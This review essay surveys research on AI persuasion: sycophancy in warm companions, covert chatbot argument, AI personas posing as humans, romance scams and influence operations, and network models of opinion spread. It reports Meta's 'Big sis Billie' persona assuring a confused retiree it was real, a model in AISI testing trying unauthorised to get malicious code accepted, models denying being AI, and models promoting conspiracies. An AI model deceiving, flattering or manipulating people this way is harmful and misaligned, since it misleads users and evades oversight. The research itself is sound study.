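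Warmth can also hinder persuasion because a warm model tends to agree with its user. Kirk and colleagues tested their steered model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Its score was 37% at the coldest setting they tried and 89% at the warmest. To change someone's mind, an AI has to disagree with them at some point. A company could train a companion to be both warm and argumentative, but one trained only to please would tend to strengthen its user's existing beliefs, as Barnes expected.

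People also respond differently to disagreement from an AI than from a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's first answer. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies believed that an AI has no real opinions or cannot change them, which makes arguing with it seem pointless.

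Attachment might weaken this advantage. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users rated the warm models 11 points more conscious and 14 points closer to a friend than the cold ones. If people come to see an AI as somebody with its own opinions, they may argue with it as they would with a friend, or they may avoid arguing to keep the conversation pleasant. Tomaino's participants had no relationship with their partners, so the experiments cannot show which is more likely.

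### Trust over several conversations

Attachment is only one way a relationship could make someone more persuasive. People also learn over time whether a friend's advice is any good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this about an AI's advice.

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each of which had a correct answer. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. For the first four, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In some experiments but not others, participants found out after each conversation whether their new answer was correct.

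With this feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive. Participants could read the assistant's reasoning in every conversation but did not notice that it was always wrong.

People tended to rely on the helpful assistant from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw it make mistakes. In a fourth experiment, which gave participants feedback, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Many people may trust a chatbot within five minutes as much as they would trust a human stranger after months. If so, a long relationship would add less to the AI's influence, at least on questions that seem to have a factual answer.

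A relationship could still help an AI keep a person's trust once it has it. In daily life, people often find out whether advice was right, as the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments did. A man who follows his companion's directions to a restaurant soon learns whether they were correct. He gets no such feedback after adopting its opinion on immigration, so a companion with a good record on restaurants could keep his confidence on subjects where he cannot check it. The experiments came close to this situation when the assistant gave four correct answers and then argued for a wrong one. In the first experiment, 24 people were in this situation, and the assistant still succeeded significantly more often than chance. But all the questions were of the same kind, the relationship lasted only five short conversations, and the participants in that experiment were students.

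Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in these conversations, although compliments failed in Harborview. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so an assistant may have flattered people who were already coming round to its view. Alternatively, a compliment that fits what someone has just said may work better than a stock greeting.

*Talk2AI*, by Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with the same AI model in spring 2025. Each participant discussed climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion, how firmly they still held their original arguments and how human it had felt. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. The researchers published the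 conversations with these answers, so others can trace how a person's responses to one model develop over a month.

The study's design limits what those answers can show about relationships. Everyone in the dataset had all four conversations, so they can't be compared with a randomly assigned group that first used the model in week four. The researchers did not vary the model's warmth, and they told it to point out fallacies and never let the user change the subject, behavior few people would accept from a friend. Of the 2,644 people who registered, fewer than a third completed all four weeks. If those who found the model irritating dropped out, the remaining participants may look more receptive than people in general. Any survey of companion users has a similar problem, because people who have talked with the same AI for a year almost certainly didn't mind what it said.

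### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to the situation that people worry about, in which an AI that someone uses anyway slips political arguments into ordinary conversation. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them that it was doing so.
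- A second group used the same kind of chatbot without this modification.
- A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

After eight weeks, the chatbot's covert arguments had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

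The true effect could be zero or a few times larger than the estimate of 0.034. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Part of the contrast may be due to timing. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument someone read in the first week. If about 40% of it remained after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation would still have an effect of

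0.36 × 0.4 ≈ 0.14

which is four times that of the covert chatbot.

The more important difference is probably in whether users received the arguments. The researchers arranged a conversation about the policy for every participant in the third group, but in the first group the chatbot could make its arguments only if the user raised the subject. Suppose that one user in ten ever did, and that the covert arguments moved those users as much as an open conversation would have. The group's average shift would then be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, almost exactly what the researchers found. But the average would be the same if everyone came across the arguments several times and hardly anyone took notice. In the first case, the chatbot is very persuasive but seldom gets the chance, while in the second, passing remarks do not persuade people however often they hear them. These explanations have quite different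 implications for a companion that can choose the subject itself, but the overall effect is not enough to tell which is right.

Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The low reply rates to the texts that campaign chatbots sent in 2026 fit this conclusion. For the same reason, a company would probably pay more than the $1 per persuaded user estimated from the results of Chen and colleagues. That estimate assumed full political conversations, but if an AI waits for its users to bring up a policy, most of its conversations will be about something else.

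However, the experiment tested an assistant, and people may not become attached to a chatbot after eight weeks of asking it for recipes and help with emails. The researchers did not try to make their chatbot warm or to encourage people to confide in it. It argued about one economic policy, which people may discuss with a companion less often than health, religion or whether to leave a partner. They bring up those subjects because they want someone's opinion. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, reliance on the AI increased most in conversations of this kind.

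Secrecy was also a handicap, because a chatbot that must not reveal its purpose cannot start the subject, press a point or return to it the next day. Human friends do all three openly. A woman who wants her husband to vote for the tram line, for example, can bring it up herself. A companion might achieve more through one open discussion than through months of hints, and attachment may matter most in getting the user to agree to that discussion.

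The third group had already used a chatbot for weeks when they had their open conversation, and their opinions moved by 21 percentage points. Chen, Kalla and Le found an effect of about 20 points on support for lower college fees among people who had never used their chatbots before. The similarity suggests that familiarity with a chatbot adds little to how readily people accept its open arguments. But the two experiments concerned different policies, and some policies are much easier to argue for than others. A proper comparison would have required a fourth group that had the open conversation without the weeks of use.

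### The missing experiment

To measure what attachment adds, researchers would have to randomise the relationship first and attempt persuasion afterwards. They could recruit people who are curious about AI companions and give each of them a warm or a cold one, for a day, a month or six months. At the end, each person would have a conversation about the same issue, with the same arguments, either with their own companion or with an AI they had never met. The contribution of the relationship would be

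(opinion change with their own companion) − (opinion change with the unfamiliar AI)

and the researchers could see whether it grows with the length and warmth of the relationship.

Some of that difference might come from the companion's information about its user. For example, a companion with notes about its user's worries over rent can mention the price of a tram ticket. The researchers could separate this from the effect of the user's affection by giving some of the unfamiliar AIs the companion's notes.

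The experiment would also need a part in which participants can ignore the companion. The companion would raise the issue during an ordinary evening, and the researchers would record whether the user answers, changes the subject or closes the app. Without this part, they would miss the user's decision whether to listen, which is where attachment may help most. Some months later, they would ask for opinions again and include something that takes more commitment than moving a slider, such as signing a petition.

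Such a study would be large. If opinion change varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between a companion and an unfamiliar AI would require about 1,600 people in each of the two groups. That is nearly the size of Kirk and colleagues' whole trial for a single comparison, but it is feasible. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the UK's AI Security Institute, where some of Kirk's co-authors work, describes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years. But the persuasion result it highlights comes from short text conversations.

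Several studies have some of the elements needed to test how much attachment adds to an AI's influence. Cathy Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks in 2025, randomly varying whether it spoke or wrote and what they talked about, but they measured loneliness and dependence, not persuasion. Jones and colleagues randomised an assistant's record over five conversations, but not its warmth. Kalla and his co-authors studied eight weeks of real use and an open attempt at persuasion, but had no comparison group without the eight weeks of use.

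Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing this when they randomised the AI's warmth, repeated the conversations for a month and measured support for policies and donations along the way. Their data could show whether people become easier to persuade between the first week and the fourth, and whether this happens faster with a warm model. A change over the weeks would be harder to interpret than a difference between randomised groups, because people may also tire of the tasks or have already discussed the topics on which they were easiest to move. A comparison with the single-session group cannot settle this, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies and the single-session group did not talk with the AI again after the month.

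A longer version would raise ethical problems that a ten-minute conversation does not, because researchers would have to let people become attached to an AI over months and then use that attachment to change their minds. They could limit the harm by choosing true, fairly unimportant claims and explaining everything afterwards. But people may hold unimportant opinions so loosely that any competent chatbot can shift them, which would leave nothing for attachment to add. A close friend's word might make the difference in more serious matters, such as whether to trust a doctor or stay in a religious community, but few ethics committees would let researchers experiment with those beliefs.

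## AI agents that pass as human friends or lovers

The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew that their partner was an AI. A covert AI contact, which passes as human, can claim personal experience that an open companion cannot. If a woman discusses her city's planned tram line with an open companion, she knows that it doesn't vote or pay taxes there. But a man she has been messaging for weeks could tell her that he rents a flat two streets from the route and that his landlord has already mentioned raising the rent. If he is an AI, this is false, but she will probably take it as seriously as a neighbour's experience.

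Passing as human matters most when people wait for others before they act. Workers are not reassured when a chatbot they know is an AI supports a strike, because it has no job to lose. An agent that passes as human can claim to work for the same employer and to be just as afraid of being fired. It can also claim to belong to the listener's church, party or ethnic group, so that its view seems to be shared by people like her. The listener is still hearing from only one apparent person, unless someone uses several such agents on her.

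Passing as human can also make an AI less persuasive. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back more and were harder to persuade when they thought their partner was human. An AI posing as human also has to write at a believable length and speed, and under those limits AI did no better than coached debaters. It would still argue well, but any further advantage would have to come from the relationship.

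### Closeness after fifteen minutes

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested how close people feel to an AI they believe is human. Their 492 participants, students aged 18 to 35 recruited through German universities, spent about 15 minutes on a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering the same increasingly personal questions.

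In the first study, 322 participants expected to swap answers with another student of the same sex. In fact, the researchers had collected all the answers beforehand. Some came from six real students. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer on their behalf. Half of the participants got eight small-talk questions. The other half got eight "deep-talk" questions, for example about their most treasured memory or what they valued most in a friendship. Afterwards, they chose one of nine pictures of two circles, which overlapped more the closer they felt to their partner. The average scores were:

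| Conversation | Answers from a human | Answers from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |

The humans' lead in small talk could easily have been chance. The AI's lead in deep talk was statistically significant, though a gap that large would still turn up about 3% of the time if the two sets of answers worked equally well. Across both kinds of conversation, the AI and the humans did about equally well.

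Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better in deep talk because it disclosed more about itself. They used software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life, and the AI's answers scored 38, compared with 32 for the students' answers. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, and they also disclosed slightly more in return. A student who tells a stranger about a painful memory risks an unkind response or later embarrassment, while an AI can invent such a memory without either risk.

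This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The deep-talk comparison rests on only 12 sets of answers, and the researchers did not randomize self-disclosure. The AI's answers may also have been warmer or better written. Counting words such as "I", "happy" and "friend" cannot distinguish real self-disclosure from pleasant clichés.

The second study used only deep talk and tested how labeling the partner as an AI affected closeness. Kleinert and colleagues compared 164 people from the first study, who thought their partner was human, with 170 new participants, who were told to expect an AI. About half of the new participants were in fact reading the students' answers. Closeness averaged 4.17 among people who believed their partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI. The second group also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words compared with 198. Even so, they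 felt closer to their partner at the end of the exercise than near the beginning.

The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Among participants who believed their partner was human, the AI's answers scored about 0.6 points higher than the students'. Among those who expected an AI, the published averages imply that both scored about 3.7. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's lead was not significant (p = 0.155), so the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The study gives better evidence that people feel less close to any partner they believe is an AI.

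Nobody in either study had a real conversation, because the answers were written weeks earlier and could not respond to what participants said. A current model that could reply might do much better than PaLM 2 did in 2024, but a human trying to make friends might also do better than students filling in answers in a laboratory. Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but almost half of the participants sent their partner the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse. They did not test whether closeness made participants easier to persuade.

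### Romance scams and a week-long test

Criminals already use covert relationships to change what people do. In romance-baiting scams, they spend weeks or months winning someone's affection or friendship by text, then persuade the person to put money into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most of the insiders were human trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. The others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

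According to Gressel and colleagues, 87% of the labour in these scams is conversation that AI could take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where that share of the staff contacted targets and built trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% handled management and technical work, and stepped in when it was time to ask for money. Insiders from other compounds said work was split similarly there, but the share may differ elsewhere.

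From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said people in their operation used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None described an AI that ran a whole relationship by itself, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less. Victims were therefore usually talking to a person helped by AI.

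OpenAI found that most scammers' requests to ChatGPT were for simple tasks such as translation, although some scammers pasted in a target's messages and asked the model to continue as the invented character. One scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) went further, using a flirtatious chatbot to greet Indonesian men who had clicked on an advertisement for a dating service, and then a mix of automation and human operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another network whose members held long romantic conversations under false identities. Judging by the scammers' own messages, both operations appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets, but OpenAI could not verify how much money they took. Anthropic (2025) reported a romance scam bot that ran on AI models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)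 mentioned a network of fake dating apps.

To find out whether an AI could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment with 22 people, most of them from one university's community. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online and that both of their partners were human. One partner was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and wrote short, informal messages at a human pace. Participants texted each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and all conversations were platonic.

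The human operators were people recruited at the first author's university, not scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted with participants as part of their normal work. Both partners followed a similar plan for the week. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped improve.

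Ten participants (about 46%) installed the app for the AI, and four (18%) did so for the human. Participants also rated the AI higher on emotional trust, overall trust and how connected they felt to it. The AI also scored higher on reliability and trust in online conversation, but those differences could have been due to chance. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One said the AI's character was "a very good listener", and another called the conversations "almost addictive".

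The trust ratings are the better evidence because every participant rated both partners, which makes a small sample more informative. The result for the apps is much less certain. With 22 people, the difference between ten installs and four is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Some of the gap may also be due to the pretext, since one request was to try an app that a new friend had worked on, which is a small favour, and the other was just to try a puzzle game.

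The human partners may also have been easy to beat. A university employee who chats for a study has less reason to be attentive than someone who wants a friend, and much less than a scammer under threat of punishment. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than their operators. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study, so participants had good reason to think the app was safe. This affects both figures equally, but it makes 46% a poor estimate of how often people would do the same for a stranger who texted them unexpectedly.

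It is also unclear how completely the AI deceived people. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and some participants did say they had briefly suspected the AI and then accepted its explanation. Others may have had doubts all week and kept chatting because they enjoyed it. If so, people may trust a contact without being fully convinced that it is human.

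Asking the AI whether it was human would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models of the time to stay in character, then asked them five such questions, 20 times each. None of the replies disclosed that the model was an AI. Automatic filters were no better at detecting the scam. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams but only 2% of invented romance-baiting conversations, and those for the wrong reasons. Messages from a false friend look much like messages from a real one until the false friend asks for money or a vote.

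### A labelled chatbot that claimed to be human

Whether a chatbot is an open companion or a covert contact depends on what the user believes, which may not match the chatbot's label. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes such a case. Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke and had recently become confused. On Facebook Messenger, he messaged "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta itself had created as a kind of older sister. The chatbot flirted with him, proposed a meeting and gave him an address in New York. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was.

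In March 2025, he set off to visit. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of it, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later. In this case, one AI agent passing as human influenced him more than his wife and children did.

Meta disclosed that AI generated Billie's messages in a notice at the top of the chat, and put the letters "AI" in small type under the name. But the first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, while a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, stayed beside the picture. Kleinert and colleagues told participants plainly, before they began, what they would be talking to, so their finding that a label reduces closeness may not apply to small print that the chatbot contradicts. That would be a problem for any disclosure law that requires only a notice.

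The case shows that a chatbot can do this, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Wongbandue's illness made him unusually easy to mislead, and he may have been just as vulnerable to a human stranger. He and the chatbot exchanged only about a thousand words, so his trust did not come from a long relationship. No person was trying to get him to travel. According to Horwitz, Meta's internal rules did not forbid its chatbots from claiming to be real or suggesting meetings in person, and employees said the rules reflected the company's wish to increase engagement. Four months after Wongbandue's death, the same persona was still inviting a reporter on dates. Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it let chatbots tell users they were real people.

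### From money to beliefs

Even if many people do what a friend asks, that is weak evidence that the friend could change their political views. Installing an app, for example, takes a minute and doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the chatbots that got the most people to sign were not noticeably the ones that changed attitudes most.

Real romance scams come closer to changing beliefs, because the victim has to accept that an unfamiliar investment is sound. One victim told Gressel and colleagues that she had thought the investment too risky and had refused for a long time. Her supposed partner praised her caution, asked her only to help manage his own account and talked about the life they would build together, and she gradually gave in. The relationship seems to have worn down her resistance over several weeks, an effect that none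 of the chatbot experiments has tested.

Still, the scam victim had no opposing view of the investment to give up, and her friends were not debating it. The scam also supplied false evidence, since these platforms show victims early profits and sometimes let them withdraw some of the money. By contrast, someone who opposes immigration may have held that opinion for twenty years, share it with people she likes and hear it defended every week. An AI posing as her friend has no equivalent of those early profits to convince her that she was wrong.

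The scammers' success also depends on choosing their victims. They look for people who are lonely, trusting and well off, and drop those who keep raising doubts. They can profit even if most targets give them nothing, because a single victim may hand over tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a gang approaches 1,000 people and takes $50,000 from one of them, it earns an average of $50 per person approached, while a political campaign with the same success rate gains only one vote.

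AI could change this calculation by carrying on weeks of conversation with little human labor, but the campaign would still need people to reply, and its organizers would want to reach many who are neither lonely nor trusting. Covert relationships make more sense against a few people whose decisions matter a lot, such as an official with access to secrets or a journalist with a large audience.

An AI that passes as human might also persuade people with personal stories better than a chatbot known to be an AI, though neither the evidence from scams nor the experiments test this. Human canvassers changed voters' attitudes towards immigrants by exchanging personal stories with them, but the same method worked relatively poorly for AI, possibly because a chatbot has no life to tell stories about. If so, an AI that people believed was human might regain the effect by making up a story, for example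 about an immigrant grandmother. Nobody knows whether people would keep their new opinion after learning that the story was false.

### Political and intelligence uses

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe few attempts to influence politics through covert AI relationships, and no confirmed case in which an AI posing as a friend or lover changed someone's political views. Most of the operations that AI companies reported used the companies' models to write posts and articles for a wide audience under false names.

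OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes the case closest to an intelligence operation. A small group of users, probably in China, had ChatGPT draft emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting firm. The emails flattered the recipients, offered them well-paid advisory work and tried to move them to a video call. OpenAI thought they resembled a foreign intelligence service's first approach to a possible recruit. It could not establish that anyone had sent the emails and found no evidence of replies. The users had the model draft an opening message rather than carry on a relationship.

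OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert campaign whose operators invented personas living in the United States, some of them as Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who was criticising the country. OpenAI described this as an apparently new tactic. The personas combined a false group identity with the standing of a peer, the two things that set covert contacts apart. The operators focused on one person with an audience and encouraged views he or she had already expressed, which is easier than changing them. However, the personas were strangers offering encouragement online, which is far from friendship.

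A Russian operation went further in building working relationships. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the operation set up a false research centre in Latin America, apparently run by a person who did not exist, and recruited local people to do its research. They seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that their employer was Russian. The operators used the invented identity to get people to work for them, but nothing suggests that the workers changed their own opinions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also covers an Iranian group that used invented journalists to spread its messages. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked institute that listed real experts without their consent to borrow their credibility.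 The institute's posts reached few people.

Larger operations have not necessarily relied on closer contact. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Chinese operation that used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, mainly to flood discussions and harass dissidents. When it attacked Sanae Takaichi, by then Japan's prime minister, none of the videos OpenAI could find had more than four views. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns affect public opinion.

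AISI also cites reports that extremist groups use AI to recruit more widely, and that state-linked actors use it to create false identities and get IT jobs at Western companies. It says that in its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a security challenge tried, without authorisation, to persuade a software project's human maintainer to accept malicious code. An AI may therefore attempt this kind of influence even when no person has planned it.

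The small number of cases is only weak evidence that such relationships are rare. AI companies can see how people use their models, but the Chinese operators also ran other models on their own computers, where no outside company could watch. Scams come to light because victims lose money and some go to the police. A woman who changed her vote after months of messages from an invented neighbour would have lost nothing she knew of, and would have no reason to report him.

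## What happens to a whole network when many people have AI contacts

An AI that persuades one person may also influence people who never use it, because that person can repeat its claims to a spouse or colleagues. Nobody has measured how far beliefs spread this way through a real social network. Researchers have modeled the whole process mathematically and tested parts of it in experiments, such as whether people pass on what an AI has told them.

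### AI contacts in the ring of 24

In the ring of 24 people described earlier, each person knows the two nearest people on either side and adopts a belief once two of their contacts hold it. Without AI, a lone believer converts nobody. If everyone also has a companion that already holds the belief, each person needs only one human contact who believes it, so the belief spreads from the lone believer to the whole ring. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether people treat a companion's opinion like a friend's when they decide what to believe.

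If people count the companion as a contact, it is one of the two sources they need, so they need only one human contact who holds the belief. The belief then spreads as if the threshold were 1, and a single human believer reaches everyone in 6 steps. If people do not count the companion, the single believer still converts nobody.

The belief can spread even if only half of the people have companions. Suppose the odd-numbered people have companions and person 1 already holds the belief. Persons 3 and 23 adopt it in the first step, because each has a companion and knows person 1. Person 2 has no companion, but she adopts it in the second step because she now knows two believers, persons 1 and 3. The belief keeps spreading this way, first to companion users and then to the others, until everyone holds it after 7 steps.

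If only every third person has a companion (persons 1, 4, 7 and so on), how far the belief spreads depends on where it starts. Person 1 converts nobody, because none of his four contacts has a companion. Person 2 has two contacts with companions, and a belief that starts with her reaches everyone in 9 steps.

Covert personas could have a larger effect, because one person may have several as contacts. If everyone on the ring has two such personas and both hold the belief, everyone adopts it in the first step, even if no human held it before.

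All this assumes that people count the contacts who believe and ignore the rest. Suppose instead that people adopt a belief once at least half of their contacts hold it. Someone with four human contacts then needs two believers. A companion gives her a fifth contact, which raises the number to three. If the companion believes, she still needs two people, so it makes no difference. If it rejects the belief, she needs three of the four people. If everyone had a companion that rejected the belief, two neighbouring believers would convert nobody, although they could convert the whole ring without AI.

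### Opinions that shift by degrees

On the ring, a person either holds a belief or does not. In other models, opinions fall on a scale, for example from 0 (firmly against a new tram line) to 1 (firmly in favour). In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the current opinions of those around them.

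To add companions to this model, let s be the weight people give to their original view and w the companion's share of the social influence on them. Let m be the average original view and c the companion's view, which never changes. If s and w are the same for everyone and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion x changes from one round to the next as follows:

x(t + 1) = s·m + (1 − s)·[(1 − w)·x(t) + w·c]

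It settles at

(s·m + (1 − s)·w·c) / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − w))

Suppose people give half the weight to their original view (s = 0.5) and the companion has a fifth of the social influence (w = 0.2). The average person starts slightly against the tram line (m = 0.4), and every companion is entirely in favour (c = 1). After one round, the average moves from 0.40 to 0.46, entirely because of the companions. In the next round, people also hear from friends whose opinions have moved, and the average rises to about 0.48. It settles at 0.50, so the influence people pass on to each other adds two thirds to the companions' direct effect.

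The result depends heavily on how firmly people hold their original views. If people give those views 90% of the weight, the same companions move the average only to 0.41. If they give them no weight, the average eventually reaches the companion's view, however small the companion's share of influence. That is partly a weakness of the model, in which nobody gets bored with the companion or starts to distrust it.

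The model can also estimate the effect on people who have no companion. Suppose that a tenth of the population has one, roughly the share of British adults who use AI for companionship every week, and that everyone hears from a cross-section of the population. With the other numbers unchanged, the average opinion settles at 0.41, with companion users at about 0.465 and everyone else at about 0.406. People without companions barely change their opinions, but there are so many of them that they account for nearly half of the total change.

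Most companions do not argue for a shared position, and many tend to agree with their users. If each companion repeats its user's original view, the population's average view does not move, but people hold on to their original views more firmly. In the example, the weight on a person's original view rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Two people who start at 0.2 and 0.8, in a population that averages 0.5, would normally end up 0.30 apart, but with agreeable companions they end up 0.36 apart. This is a small version of the hardening of existing beliefs that Barnes feared.

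### AI that edits what people tell each other

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) applies the Friedkin–Johnsen model to AI that rewrites people's messages to one another. For more than two years, for example, LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts. In the model, such an AI acts as an "invisible neighbor" with the same opinion, c, for everyone. If it moves each message a fraction w of the way towards c, the average opinion settles at the same value as with companions.

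To test whether AI changes opinions in this way, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to turn arguments into posts or improve existing posts. Although they told the models to keep the meaning, the models changed how favourable the texts were towards the topic. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 made the Twitter posts it improved more favourable to feminism and abortion but less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions in similar directions.

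The researchers then simulated the spread of opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When Gemma edited the posts of 60% of them, the average opinion moved toward Gemma's bias. In the most extreme case, the final shift was 8.9 times the average change that Gemma's edits would have made to people's original opinions.

Such amplification does not always happen. In the tram example, an edit would raise an average message by 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.52, but the average opinion would rise by only 0.10 in the long run. By a formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues derive, the final shift in that example would be larger than the edit only if people gave their original views less than about 44% of the weight. The researchers measured the AI's bias and used a real network, but they invented the users' original opinions and stubbornness. The figure of 8.9 therefore shows what the model can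 produce and is a poor guide to what AI editing has done on Twitter.

They also tested a feature of X, formerly Twitter, in which Grok, an AI, explains posts to readers. They had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Its comments supported the writer's position 35% of the time when the post was in favour and more than half of the time when it was against. The researchers traced the difference to one of X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, they could no longer detect a bias. This means that a company can change the model's c for all its users by editing one line of instructions.

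### Whether people pass on what an AI told them

In both the ring and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people who change their minds go on to influence others, but someone who picks up a strange idea from a chatbot might prefer to keep it to himself.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false.

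The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could have been due to chance. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, so its safeguards made little difference.

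When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in a theory by just 4.6 points when promoting it, about a third of the earlier effect, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the ordinary version's effect. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion.

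People also gave up their new beliefs readily when the AI corrected itself. In the first experiment, the AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and someone who has believed a theory for months and defended it to friends might be much harder to convince.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about their theory, both before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers told four newer models to promote or rebut the theories and gave them permission to invent evidence. These were the results when they told the models to promote a theory:

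| Model | Change in belief (0–100) | Change in share of people who would post in support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | No detectable change |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 percentage points |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models greatly increased belief but had little effect on what people would post, and even the increases of 8.8 and 8.5 points could have been due to chance. Arguing against the theories had a much larger effect. Across the four models, it reduced the share of people who would post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2.

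In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory changed people's posts about three times as much as promoting it. The same pattern appeared even among participants whose belief had not moved in the AI's direction. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, perhaps because spreading a false story can damage their reputation.

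If people kept quiet about everything an AI had persuaded them of, its influence would not spread far. Suppose everyone on the ring has a companion that counts as a contact, but only the first believer talks about the belief. He converts his four contacts, and the belief spreads no further. In the tram example, the average would stay at 0.46 instead of rising to 0.50, because people would keep hearing their friends' original opinions.

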